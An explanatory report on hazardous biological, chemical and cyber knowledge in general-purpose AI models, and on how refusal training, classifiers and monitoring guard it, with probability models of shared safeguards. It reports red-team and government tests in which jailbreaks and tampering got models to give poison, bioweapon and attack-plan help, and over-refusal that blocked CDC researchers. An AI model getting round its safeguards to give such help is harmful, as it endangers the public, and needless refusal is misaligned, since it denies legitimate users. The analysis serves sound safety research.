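# Hazardous knowledge in general-purpose AI models and the risk of bypassed safeguards

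## What hazardous knowledge does a general-purpose model hold, and what guards it?

A general-purpose AI model, such as those behind Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT and Moonshot AI's Kimi, is a computer program that has learned from broad data and can do many kinds of task, from translating a letter to writing software or planning an experiment. Some of what it learns is hazardous knowledge, meaning facts, procedures and problem-solving skill that would materially help someone cause serious harm. The usual concerns are biological weapons, chemical weapons and attacks on computer systems. Developers rarely withhold a model entirely, because it also serves doctors, students and programmers. They try to control who can use which parts of its knowledge by adding safeguards, which are measures that stop the model from giving harmful help.

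### How the knowledge gets in

Most of the knowledge comes from pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of development. Developers gather web pages, scientific papers and computer code, and have the model predict, piece by piece, what comes next in each text. After a wrong prediction, an algorithm slightly adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that set how strongly each unit of its network affects the next. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 experts, estimates that pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a model with 501.3 billion weights, pretrained on 23.8 trillion tokens, which are words or fragments of words.

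A model learns its facts during training. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) traces factual recall mainly to the MLP layers, blocks of weights that recur throughout the network and link one internal pattern to others. For example, when the patterns for "Michael" and "Jordan" are both active, these layers respond to the combination and add what the model has learned about Michael Jordan. *LMEnt* (2025) tested a small model every 20,000 training steps and found that it had learned facts by the first test and afterwards kept learning some and losing others.

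In a shorter stage that follows, called post-training, developers train the model further on chosen examples and reward the answers they prefer. This turns a text predictor into an assistant. Developers also teach the model to refuse during this stage.

### Why it comes along with ordinary science

Much hazardous knowledge is dual-use, meaning useful for both beneficial and harmful ends. The knowledge needed to make a vaccine overlaps with the knowledge needed to make a biological weapon, as Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) point out in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*. The skills that secure a computer network also overlap with those used to break into one. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) sorts knowledge into bands, with general biology, such as what mitochondria do, at one end and a recipe for smallpox at the other. Expert virology falls in between,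 including reverse genetics, the set of techniques for reconstructing viruses in the laboratory. This middle band is the difficult one because graduate students learn it for good reasons and a weapon-maker would need it too.

The overlap extends to the weights. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (Jin, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes hazardous and general knowledge as entangled in the same weights. One piece of evidence is an experiment by Li and colleagues, who altered a small model, Zephyr-7B, to remove hazardous knowledge of biology and cybersecurity. Its score on college biology barely moved, from 65.3 to 64.6 per cent, but its score on ordinary virology questions fell from 52.4 to 22.9 per cent, which is no better than guessing. Some of this damage probably occurred because the researchers used encyclopedia text rather than biology papers to mark what the model should keep.

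The overlap between hazardous and useful knowledge varies by field. Li and colleagues think the history of weapons programmes could be removed from a model with little harm to its knowledge of medicine or general biology. They think much less could be safely removed in cybersecurity, where most knowledge is useful for both attack and defence.

### Facts, troubleshooting and reasoning

"Knowledge" here covers several abilities, and a test or safeguard that addresses one can miss another. The simplest is recalling facts, such as a property of a compound, the name of a technique, or the steps of a published protocol.

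Troubleshooting an experiment takes tacit knowledge, which textbooks leave out and scientists learn from colleagues. SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, a biosecurity organisation's account of its own tests, reports that models have this knowledge even though they have only read text. According to SecureBio, fragments of it are scattered across papers, online forums and patents, and a model that has read them all can offer something like the combined advice of hundreds of specialists.

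Models can also reason their way to answers that were never in their training data. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, which lets them break a hard problem into easier ones. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, such systems solved problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad at gold-medal level in 2025. The organisers set new problems each year, so looking up an old solution would not have been enough. The evidence in biology is less clear. Reflection AI tested 13 open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) on World-Class Biology, a set of 96 free-form questions about research scenarios. The best, Kimi K3, got 47.9 per cent right, while biologists with doctorates average below 14 per cent. However, it is hard to rule out that some of those answers, or close relatives of them, were in the training text. This matters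 for any plan to leave dangerous documents out of the training data, because a model that reasons well may work out some of the missing information.

### How researchers measure it

The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP), published by Li and colleagues, is one of two tests that come up repeatedly. It consists of several thousand four-option multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, which cost more than $200,000 to write. It is called a proxy because a public exam on weapons-making would itself be a hazard, so Li and colleagues chose questions about precursors, neighbours or components of the dangerous knowledge. They had other experts screen the biology and chemistry questions for sensitive content, and held back 122 biology questions as too sensitive. Two models scored about as well on these as on the public biology questions, which suggests that,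 at least in biology, scores on the public questions track the dangerous knowledge itself.

In the usual procedure the model does not write an answer at all. The tester feeds in the question and compares the probabilities that the model assigns to the letters A, B, C and D as the next piece of text:

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{\ell \in \{A,B,C,D\}} \log p(\ell \mid x)$$

Here $x$ is the question and $\hat{y}$ is the letter that counts as the model's answer. Random guessing scores 25 per cent. The tester takes the answer from the model's probabilities, so the model cannot refuse, and the score reflects the knowledge stored in its weights more than what it would tell a user.

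The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) measures troubleshooting skill. According to SecureBio, virologists averaging almost six years of research experience submitted more than 500 problems from their own laboratory work. Other experts reviewed each problem blind, and the team removed any that a non-expert could answer with a web search. That left 322 questions, 221 of them with an image. A harmless question in the same style might be, "A student adds baker's yeast to a flask of sugar broth, and the next morning the broth is still clear. Which of these could explain it: the broth was too hot when the yeast went in, the yeast was years out of date, the flask was glass rather than plastic, or the student left out the sugar?"

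In the multiple-response version, the model gets credit only if it picks every correct statement and no incorrect one. Random guessing gets a four-statement question right about one time in 16, and a ten-statement question right about one time in 1,000. Random guessing therefore scores far lower on VCT than on WMDP.

| Test | Human experts | Earlier models | Open-weight models in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
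| WMDP, biology | about 60% | GPT-4: 81.6% (2024) | not in Reflection AI's results |
| WMDP, chemistry | no figure | GPT-4: 59.7% (2024) | 58.6% to 78.2% |
| VCT, 2025 version | 22.1% | OpenAI's o3: 43.8% (2025) | not in Reflection AI's results |
| VCT, 2026 version, text only | 21.1% | no figure | best: 56.4% (GLM-5.2) |

The human figure for WMDP comes from AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* (2025), a commentary on the first VCT results. WMDP's biology questions no longer separate strong models well, and three of the four open-weight models in the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) scored between 83 and 87 per cent on them. Models still have room to improve on the VCT, but its expert scores need careful interpretation. The virologists got fewer than a quarter of the questions right, even though the questions came from their own specialities. SecureBio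 interprets this as a sign that a single specialist often disagrees with the answer that several agree on. Outscoring the experts therefore partly means being closer to the consensus than any one of them. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), covers a broader range of tasks and also finds that models now outperform experts with doctorates, in this case on open-ended questions, writing laboratory protocols and troubleshooting.

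A high score shows that the model contains the knowledge and will produce it in response to a suitable question, but not that the model could guide someone through a whole project. Li and colleagues say this of their own benchmark, since a model may contain the separate facts without being able to put them in order. The VCT leaves out the most hazardous virology, and it tests only single exchanges, as the talk *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals* notes. Neither test measures how often a model refuses hazardous requests. Beam and Kimi K3 score within two points of each other on the VCT, yet when Reflection AI put 398 high-risk biology requests to both, Beam refused 64.6 per cent and Kimi K3 refused 35.9 per cent.

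AI Frontiers concludes from the VCT that publicly available models raise biological risk by orders of magnitude. This goes far beyond what the test measures, because causing biological harm also requires steps such as getting materials and equipment and doing the work by hand. Uplift studies provide more direct evidence because they measure how much more people achieve with a model than with other available sources.

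Low scores can also mislead. Li and colleagues take a low score to mean that the model probably lacks the knowledge, but a safeguard can lower the score without removing any knowledge. A later revision of *Controlling risks of AI in chemical science with agents* (2023) reports that GPT-4's accuracy on the chemistry questions fell from 69 to 43 per cent inside a protective system that told it to pick answers at random whenever a question looked hazardous.

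### The safeguards, inside the model and around it

Refusal training changes the model's weights. The developer shows the model many harmful requests with refusals as the right response, mixes in harmless requests that look harmful, and rewards it for telling them apart. In the reward stage, Reflection AI used five harmful tasks for every harmless one, with another AI model as judge. Refusals of harmful requests rose by 8.3 per cent in relative terms, and helpful answers to harmless requests fell by 10.5 per cent. A later stage of training restored most of the lost helpfulness but reversed about half of the gain in refusals. Developers face some form of this tradeoff between refusal and helpfulness whenever they train a model to refuse.

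The other common safeguards are outside the weights, in the service that surrounds the model:

- Classifiers are separate AI systems that read requests or answers and block the harmful ones.
- Monitoring means that the developer looks over how people use the service, including patterns that no single message would reveal.
- Account bans cut off users whom the developer catches misusing the service.
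- Identity checks establish who a user is. They also make trusted access possible, in which vetted users get abilities that stay blocked for everyone else.

Developers combine several of these safeguards so that if one fails, others may still work, a strategy called defence in depth. None of them removes hazardous knowledge from the model. Refusal training and classifiers restrict what comes out, as Roland and colleagues put it, but leave the underlying capability intact. Data filtering tries to prevent the model from acquiring this knowledge by keeping hazardous material out of the training data, and unlearning tries to remove the knowledge after training.

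A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help its safeguards are meant to block. Many jailbreaks work for only one request or one kind of request, but a universal jailbreak works across a wide range of harmful requests. This makes a large practical difference to someone with a long, difficult project, who would otherwise have to find a new way past the safeguards for each of many questions. Tampering differs from jailbreaking in that it changes the model's weights, for example through further training that gradually removes the refusals.

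### From internal use to open weights

A model's safeguards depend on how people access it. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, describes a spectrum from systems for a company's own use, through hosted models, to weights anyone can download. Users reach a hosted model only through its developer's or a partner's servers, using an app or a programming interface (API) that lets other software send it requests.

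| Who can use the model | Safeguards that can apply |
|---|---|
| The developer's own staff | Refusal training, internal monitoring, and security that keeps thieves away from the weights |
| Selected partners, on hosted access | All of the above, plus identity checks, classifiers and the power to withdraw access |
| The public, on hosted access | Refusal training, classifiers, monitoring and bans, with identity checks for some users or functions |
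| Anyone who downloads the weights | Refusal training, until someone trains it away, and whatever filters the person running the model chooses to add |

Outsiders know least about models that companies use only internally. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that these models get little outside scrutiny. A newer step is to release a model only to partners. In 2026, Anthropic kept its Mythos model from the general public because of its cybersecurity abilities, an example Zhang cites.

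Safeguards weaken most when a developer releases a model's weights publicly. Before release, the developer can update a filter, monitor how people use the model, revoke an account or shut down the service. It can do none of these things to a copy on someone else's machine. A company that hosts an open-weight model may add its own classifiers, but users can avoid them by running the model elsewhere. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) stresses that nobody can recall weights after release. If the developer later invents a better safeguard, it will protect only the copies whose owners choose to install it.

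Theft could put a closed model's weights in outside hands without the developer choosing to release them. The thief could then remove the model's refusals, as anyone can with an open-weight model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* identified no confirmed public case of such theft as of December 2025, but expressed doubt that AI data centres could withstand the most capable attackers.

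## Is a general-purpose model a single point of failure?

On a hosted model, many of the same safeguards restrict access to all of the model's hazardous knowledge, from virology to software security, so someone who bypasses them in one field may gain access to the others too. Engineers call such a part a single point of failure, meaning that its failure alone makes the whole system fail. A router that carries all of an office's internet traffic is an example. The usual remedy is a backup. NASA, for instance, requires its crewed space systems to tolerate at least one failure without a catastrophe, and uses safety analysis to decide whether the backup should be of the same kind or a different one.

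Applied to the misuse of AI, the argument has five steps:

1. One model holds hazardous knowledge from several fields.
2. The same safeguards protect all of it.
3. A bypass that works in one field therefore works in the others.
4. Nothing else stands between the attacker and serious harm.
5. It would be safer to spread the knowledge over separate models, each with its own safeguards.

Test scores in virology, chemistry and cybersecurity support the claim that one model can hold hazardous knowledge from several fields. There are still obstacles to using that knowledge in an attack, because hosted models usually have several layers of protection and an attack takes more than answers. The model is therefore at most a single point of failure for control over the knowledge. It is harder to judge whether the fields share the same protection and whether separate models would be safer.

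### Earlier uses of the idea

Computer security experts had a similar debate before AI researchers did. In 2003, a group of them argued that software monocultures, in which nearly everyone runs the same program, were dangerous and that Microsoft was the largest creator of them. Schneier (2010), one of the group, explains in *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture* that everything in a monoculture is vulnerable to the same attack. He compares this to the Irish potato famine of the 1840s, when farmers had planted a single variety and the genetically identical plants succumbed together. Marcus Ranum, who debated Schneier, rejected the group's argument.

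*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani et al., 2021) applies the term "single point of failure" to foundation models, roughly another name for general-purpose models. Its security chapter compares a foundation model to an operating system. Many applications depend on the model, so a flaw in it can become a flaw in all of them. If an attacker plants malicious examples in the training data, every application adapted from the model may inherit the damage. If the model memorises a company's private records, all of those applications may leak them. *10 Security and Privacy Problems in Large Foundation Models* (Jia, Liu and Gong, 2021) also compares these models to operating systems and describes a security or privacy problem in one as a single point of failure for the AI ecosystem.

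The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) uses the term in a more economic sense, in discussing market concentration. Banks, hospitals and government agencies increasingly rely on models from a few companies, so one flaw could disrupt several sectors at once. The report adds that researchers have no established method for modelling how such a failure would spread. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) extends the concern to AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with some independence. If many agents run on a few similar models, they may share security weaknesses and fail in the same way.

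These accounts are mostly about people and organisations that depend on a model and suffer when it malfunctions. In the misuse argument, the model still works but its safeguards fail, and the victims may never have used it. Bommasani and colleagues discuss misuse in a different chapter from single points of failure. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues, 2024) comes closer to the misuse argument. It warns that because a general-purpose system has so many abilities, malicious actors with unrestricted or unmonitored access could cause large damage. This supports the concern about breadth but does not establish that one bypass would give such access in every field.

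The two problems also call for different remedies. A hospital that fears an outage can keep a second model in reserve. But adding a second model with the same hazardous knowledge does not protect against misuse, because an attacker can try both models' safeguards and needs to get past only one.

### A worked example with five fields

A simple calculation shows the benefits and limits of separate models. Suppose there are five hazardous fields, and attackers have a 10 per cent chance each year of breaking any given safeguard. All numbers in this example are invented unless a source is named. A field is "lost" if attackers break the safeguard that protects it.

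With one general-purpose model and one safeguard, there is a 10 per cent chance of losing all five fields in a year and a 90 per cent chance of losing none. Now suppose that five specialised models each cover one field, and that their safeguards fail independently, so that a break in one makes a break in another no more likely. The chances are then:

$$P(\text{at least one lost}) = 1 - 0.9^5 \approx 0.41$$

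$$P(\text{all five lost}) = 0.1^5 = 0.00001$$

The chance of losing at least one field in a year is 41 per cent. Most years with a loss are mild, since the chance of losing exactly one field is 33 per cent and the chance of losing all five is only 0.001 per cent.

Concentrating the fields in one model makes losses rarer and larger but does not change the average number of fields lost, which is 0.5 a year in both cases. The single model has a 10 per cent chance of losing all five fields, while each of the five specialised models has a 10 per cent chance of losing one.

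The better arrangement therefore depends on how harm grows with the number of fields lost. If each field adds the same amount of harm, the two arrangements are equally harmful on average. If losing any one field would be a disaster, the single model is safer, because it has a bad year one time in ten instead of four times in ten. The single-point-of-failure argument is strongest when several fields are much more dangerous together than separately.

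### Harm that needs several fields at once

Suppose an attack needs knowledge from three specific fields out of the five. With one shared safeguard, attackers still have a 10 per cent chance of getting everything they need. With separate safeguards they must break three, and the chance falls to 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1 per cent, which is a hundred times lower. If any three of the five fields would do, the chance with separate safeguards rises to about 0.9 per cent, still far below the 10 per cent with a shared one.

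The hundredfold advantage assumes that attackers must break all three safeguards in the same year. If they can keep what they learn from each break, they can break the safeguards in different years. Over ten years, each safeguard has a 65 per cent chance of failing at least once. The chance that all three have failed by then is about 28 per cent, compared with 65 per cent for the single model, so separate safeguards reduce the risk by a little over a factor of two instead of a hundred. In practice, the advantage depends on how quickly developers repair a broken safeguard and how much attackers save before they do.

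### One bypass that works on every model

The calculation also assumes that the five safeguards fail independently. If every bypass worked on all five, separation would achieve nothing, and the chance of losing all five fields would again be 10 per cent. Separation would make matters worse if each developer's safeguard also gave attackers a separate 10 per cent chance of finding such a bypass, because the chance of losing all five fields would then rise to 41 per cent.

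Reliability engineers call this a common cause failure, in which one event disables several parts that were supposed to back each other up. Jones (2025), in *Common Cause Failures Dominate and Defeat Redundancy*, a presentation from NASA's Ames Research Center, points out that adding backups cannot reduce the chance of total failure below the chance of a common cause failure. Jones says common causes typically account for about a tenth of all failures. If that figure applied here, there would be a 1 per cent chance each year that one bypass broke all five safeguards, making the loss of all five fields about a thousand times more likely than if the safeguards failed independently. The share could well be higher for AI safeguards, because Jones's figure is for engineered systems in general, while attackers look for weaknesses that work on more than one target.

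There are several reasons to expect one model's weaknesses to carry over to others. Gipiškis and colleagues report that some attacks developed on open-weight models also work on closed ones. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that models that seem independent may share vulnerabilities, because separately developed systems seem to process information in similar ways. Overlapping training data could add to the problem, according to *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*. Specialised models might also be adapted from existing models, whose weaknesses they can inherit. Bommasani and colleagues expected developers to adapt more existing models and train fewer from scratch.

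Jones recommends using backups that differ in technology and manufacturer, and avoiding shared controls. For AI, that would mean using different base models, training data and kinds of classifier, which would cost much more than five adapted copies of one model.

### A stronger shared safeguard

The comparison so far assumes that the single safeguard is no better than each of the five separate ones. In practice it might be much better, because a developer with only one model to protect can devote all of its money and expertise to that model. Bommasani and colleagues make this point about foundation models in general. An operating system or a web browser, for example, is a prime target because so much depends on it, but it can also draw on far more security resources than any single application. They call a well-protected foundation model a "security choke point".

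If pooled effort reduces the yearly chance of a break from 10 to 2 per cent, the single model's expected loss falls from 0.5 fields to 0.1, which makes it clearly better on average than five specialised models. It remains worse for harm that needs three particular fields, because the yearly chance of all three being exposed is 2 per cent, compared with 0.1 per cent for specialised models with fully independent safeguards. To match that figure, the shared safeguard's chance of a break would have to fall a hundredfold from the original 10 per cent. If one break in ten affects all five specialised models, however, a roughly ninefold reduction would be enough. The case for separate models therefore depends heavily on how independent their safeguards would be.

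| Arrangement | At least one field lost | Three particular fields lost | All five lost | Expected fields lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One general-purpose model, one safeguard | 10% | 10% | 10% | 0.5 |
| Five specialised models, independent safeguards | 41% | 0.1% | 0.001% | 0.5 |
| Five specialised models, one break in ten affects all | 39% | 1.1% | 1.0% | 0.5 |
| Five specialised models, every break affects all | 10% | 10% | 10% | 0.5 |
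| One general-purpose model, stronger safeguard | 2% | 2% | 2% | 0.1 |
| Five general-purpose models, independent safeguards | 41% | 41% | 41% | 2.0 |

The last row is closest to the current market, in which several companies each offer a model that covers all the fields. An attacker who breaks any one of these models gets everything, so the chance of losing all five fields is 41 per cent. Independence between companies does not help here, because it gives attackers more separate chances. A company that split its model into specialised parts would also achieve little while its competitors still offered undivided models with similar knowledge and weaker safeguards.

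### Is protection really shared across fields?

In the example, a general-purpose model has one safeguard that either holds or fails for all fields at once. Whether real models work this way depends partly on how their weights are organised and partly on what safeguards developers add around them.

Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, looked for weights that support harmful answers but matter little for ordinary tasks. They worked mainly with three open-weight models of 8 to 32 billion weights. They then set the weights they found, between one in 200,000 and one in 100,000 of the total, to zero. Harmful answers dropped sharply, even when the researchers had bypassed the models' refusals. Most general abilities survived, although the models followed instructions less well and refused some harmless requests.

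To find out whether different kinds of harm share these weights, the researchers selected the weights using examples of one kind, such as malware, and then tested the model on another, such as hate speech, leaving out examples that belonged to both. Harmful answers fell substantially across almost all pairs of categories. The weights selected for malware also overlapped substantially with those selected for physical harm, but barely with those the model used for trivia questions.

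This somewhat supports the idea that protection is shared. If harmful answers of different kinds depend partly on the same weights, a change to those weights is likely to affect several kinds at once. But Orgad and colleagues showed only that removing the weights disables several kinds of harmful answer, not that bypassing safeguards in one field also bypasses them in others. They describe the weights as necessary for harmful answers but not sufficient, because the model also needs its general language abilities to produce them.

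The study also had no separate test category for biology or chemistry, the fields of greatest concern here. Its five categories were adult content, hate speech, malware, physical harm and privacy violations. It did not find a compact store of dangerous facts either. In a control experiment, the same technique could not separate factual knowledge from the model's other abilities. When the researchers trained the altered models on harmful examples, harmful answers largely returned, which suggests that much of the underlying knowledge was still there.

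Safety training may cause some of the sharing. Orgad and colleagues found that harmful answers were easier to separate from useful abilities in safety-trained models than in earlier versions of the same models. In one model family, where they could test successive stages of development, the separation grew gradually and was clearest after the developers had trained the model to prefer safe answers over unsafe ones.

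A model's recognition of harm is less uniform. *The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety* (Park, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) covers three models with 7 to 9 billion weights and 11 categories of harm. The researchers gave each model pairs of similar requests, such as plans for secretly growing cannabis and for secretly growing tomatoes, and compared the model's internal activity. Part of the difference was common to all the categories, a kind of general signal of harm. The researchers subtracted this part to see what the remainder did in each category.

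The researchers then added each remainder to the model's activity while it read harmless requests. The remainder for hate, harassment and violence made all three models much more likely to judge such requests harmful. The one for malware had little effect, which suggests that the models judge malware requests harmful mainly through the general signal. Judging a request harmful and refusing it were also partly separate. In the Qwen model, the remainder for hate, harassment and violence increased judgements of harm by 60.6 percentage points but made the model refuse only 1 per cent of the requests. The remainder for illegal activity increased judgements of harm by just 5.1 points but made the model refuse 7.1 per cent. A model may therefore keep some protection in one field after losing it in another. However, these were small models, and the researchers detected refusals by searching for set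 phrases such as "I cannot", which can miss some.

Safeguards outside the model's weights differ even more between fields, because developers choose which fields they cover. In 2025, three leading developers strengthened the safeguards on new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help someone make biological weapons. A classifier that detects dangerous biology won't block requests for help with fraud. Testers have measured large differences in protection between fields on the same hosted model.

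Suppose, in the five-field example, that all five fields still share a safeguard with a 10 per cent chance of failing, but biology also has its own classifier. If the classifier fails independently one time in ten, the chance of a bypass in biology falls to 1 per cent. The chance of a bypass in all five fields also falls to 1 per cent, as does the chance of any harm that requires biology. The other four fields remain at 10 per cent, so "single point of failure" describes them better than it describes biology. A developer can therefore get much of the benefit of separate models by adding strong protection to the most dangerous field, provided that the classifier and the model do not share a weakness.

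### A single point of control

Concentration can also help prevent misuse. If many people use one hosted model, its developer can watch for misuse across every field and stop it in one place. Someone who asks about a pathogen on Monday and about avoiding a supplier's checks on Thursday looks more suspicious to a company that sees both questions than to two companies that each see only one. In their chapter on misuse, which mainly discusses disinformation and harassment, Bommasani and colleagues expected most misusers to lack the resources to develop their own models and to rely on systems run by larger organisations. They concluded that those organisations would need to detect misuse of their products.

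A central developer can also repair a safeguard for everyone at once. The yearly chance of a break doesn't measure how long it lasts, and a fast response can matter as much as a strong safeguard. Suppose the developer of the single model closes a bypass in one day, while the developers of the five specialised models, with smaller security teams, take 30 days. Both arrangements expose an average of 0.5 fields a year, but each exposure lasts 30 times as long with the specialised models.

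This advantage depends on the developer noticing the misuse. If a bypass makes harmful requests look like ordinary work, the developer may miss them in every field. The advantage also depends on the developer controlling every copy of the model. The *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), a set of tests for jailbreaks, warns that open-weight models "cannot be centrally patched". If an open-weight model offers similar knowledge, a misuser can use it instead of the monitored model.

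Even when a developer has full control over a model, stopping misuse can be disruptive. Banning one account affects one user, but withdrawing a whole model, as happened with Claude Fable 5 after a reported bypass, also cuts off all its legitimate users. The more people and businesses depend on a single model, the more disruption its withdrawal causes, and the more reason its developer has to delay.

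## How well do the safeguards on hosted models hold?

Tests on real models measure how many hours an expert needs to find a bypass, what share of attempts succeed, and how many harmful questions one bypass gets the model to answer. They do not give the yearly chance of a break, so they cannot replace the invented 10 per cent figure in the five-field example. Test results vary widely between developers and between fields, partly because the testers did not all attack the same layers of protection.

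### The path of a request

On a well-protected hosted model, a harmful request has to get past several checks. An input classifier screens the request and can block it before the model answers. If the request gets through, the model may still refuse because it was trained to. If the model starts to answer, an output classifier monitors the text as it is generated and can cut it off. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), which introduced Anthropic's version of these classifiers, compares this defence in depth to slices of Swiss cheese, where a request gets through only if the holes line up.

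Monitoring and account bans work more slowly, because a pattern of misuse takes time to appear. Developers also learn of bypasses from government testers and from bug bounties, such as Anthropic's for Claude Fable 5, which pay outsiders to report weaknesses. The developer can then retrain a classifier on examples of the bypass and install the new version on its servers.

Suspending an account does not take back information the user has already received. Hundreds of people asked ChatGPT about poisons and biological weapons from the summer of 2025 onwards, and some received step-by-step guides before OpenAI suspended their accounts, according to The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes*. Biology and terrorism experts who read some of the conversations judged the information dangerously accurate, according to The Next Web's *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon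 queries, Cisco found*. Both articles are based on reporting by the Wall Street Journal.

### Anthropic's constitutional classifiers

Anthropic has published more detailed figures for its Constitutional Classifiers than most developers publish for their own classifiers. The "constitution" is a list of written rules about what to allow and what to block. The rules for chemistry, for example, allow explanations of household chemicals and forbid help with obtaining restricted ones. A model without refusal training writes many example requests and answers, some allowed by the rules and some forbidden. Anthropic adds translated and reworded versions, along with known kinds of jailbreak, and trains smaller models to distinguish allowed from forbidden content. To cover a new danger, Anthropic can change the rules and generate new examples.

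After every token, the output classifier estimates how likely it is that the complete answer will be harmful. It stops the answer at the first token $t$ for which

$$p(\text{harmful} \mid x_1, \dots, x_t) > \tau$$

Here $x_1, \dots, x_t$ is the answer so far and $\tau$ is a threshold the developer chooses. A lower threshold catches more harmful answers but also interrupts more harmless ones.

Sharma and colleagues tested an early version of the classifier by red-teaming, in which people play the part of attackers. They invited 405 participants and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak that would answer ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Participants spent more than 3,000 hours on it, as estimated from usage logs. None got all ten answers with even half the detail an unrestricted model would give, and none got more than six with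 similar detail. One apparent complete success resulted from a programming error that let through up to 128 tokens after the classifier had flagged the output.

The version that went 3,000 hours without a universal jailbreak refused too many harmless requests for everyday use. Sharma and colleagues then built a more practical version and tested it with automated attacks. It refused more than 95 per cent of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14 per cent for the model alone. It blocked only an extra 0.38 per cent of ordinary traffic, but added 23.7 per cent to computing costs.

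*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that later human testing found 13 serious bypasses in 695,000 queries to a first-generation system. A bypass counted as serious if it answered at least six of eight target questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. Four of the 13 worked on all eight questions, and by the testers' own estimates, finding one of these took an average of 27 hours.

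The first-generation system used one classifier for requests and another for answers. Cunningham and colleagues replaced the input classifier with an "exchange classifier", which reads the answer together with the request that produced it. Testers found two serious bypasses in 226,000 queries to this system, one of which worked on all eight questions and took 100 hours to find. But the exchange classifier cost about 50 per cent more to run than the original pair.

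To reduce the cost, Anthropic split the work into two stages. A cheap check screens all traffic and sends suspicious exchanges to a more accurate classifier. A false alarm at the cheap stage leads to a second look instead of a refusal, so the developer can make that stage very suspicious. In the final design the cheap check is a linear probe, a simple formula applied to the model's own internal activity:

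$$p_t = \sigma(w \cdot a_t + b)$$

The list of numbers $a_t$ describes the model's activity at token $t$. Training sets the weights $w$ and the constant $b$, and $\sigma$ converts the result to a probability between 0 and 1. The model has to compute $a_t$ anyway to write its answer, so the probe adds almost no cost. Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* gives figures for both generations:

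| | First generation (2025) | Second generation (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Human red-teaming | over 3,000 hours, on the early version | over 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts |
| Universal jailbreaks | none in those hours; one in a bug bounty; four in the later tests | none in those hours |
| Harmless requests blocked | 0.38% | 0.05% |
| Added computing cost | 23.7% | about 1% |

The savings are large and well documented, but the gain in security is less certain. Testers found one serious bypass in 198,000 attempts on the new system. If serious bypasses were as frequent as in the first generation, testers would find between three and four on average in that many attempts, but they would still find one or none about 12 per cent of the time. Bug bounties can also miss weaknesses. The bounty on an intermediate version of the new system produced no universal jailbreak, but experts working outside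 it found some, with substantial effort and automated tools. Four months after the paper appeared, *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), also from Anthropic, reported an attack that got nearly all of the test requests past the company's deployed classifiers.

The filters block 0.05 per cent of harmless requests on average across all traffic, most of which has nothing to do with pathogens. People who work with pathogens are likely to be blocked much more often. The Next Web reports that Claude's restrictions blocked researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention during a hantavirus outbreak.

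### Government tests across developers

UK AISI has posed as an attacker to test systems from several developers. In its December 2025 report, it said it had found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested. The answers it got with these jailbreaks were nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards.

The time needed to bypass safeguards has risen sharply for some models. UK AISI compared two leading systems, released six months apart, on requests related to biological misuse. For the earlier one, an expert needed about ten minutes to find and apply a publicly known bypass. For the later one, experts had to develop a new bypass, which took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long. The change could matter even more to novices, who may be able to copy a known bypass but not invent a new one. UK AISI expects a novice would need far longer than its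 experts did.

The 40-fold rise comes from comparing two systems in one of the most heavily defended fields, so it does not describe a trend across the industry. Basic, widely available jailbreaks still worked on other recent systems. Jailbreaks were often much easier to find for requests outside biological misuse, and some systems answered certain harmful requests without any jailbreak. UK AISI attributes the unevenness mainly to differences in how much money and effort companies put into defence, and to some classifiers covering only one kind of misuse.

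In a public competition to attack AI agents, more capable models were not reliably better at resisting attacks. Differences in capability accounted for only about 10 per cent of the variation in resistance ($R^2 = 0.097$), so a developer cannot expect its safeguards to improve just because its next model is more capable.

The UK AI Security Institute's figures cover models released up to October 2025, before Anthropic published its second generation of classifiers. Developers may also have fixed the specific vulnerabilities the institute found, since it shares its results with them, according to its *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025). A jailbreak in these tests shows that the model complied, but not whether its answer was accurate or whether a novice could use it, according to the institute's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*.

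In spring 2026 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, covertly tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, two of the four produced plans for attacks with explosives and the other two produced plans for attacks on the electrical grid, each in less than 12 hours. The investigators checked the plans through research, surveillance and interviews with experts, and judged them feasible.

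Every platform's safeguards reacted at some point, by refusing, removing information or suspending an account, but the investigators got around them each time with common methods. The information was not new, but the platforms assembled it in hours instead of weeks or months. The test covered only one plan per platform and no biology, so its results cannot be used to rank the four products or judge how well their strongest classifiers work. They do show that safeguards can be triggered several times and still fail to stop a determined user.

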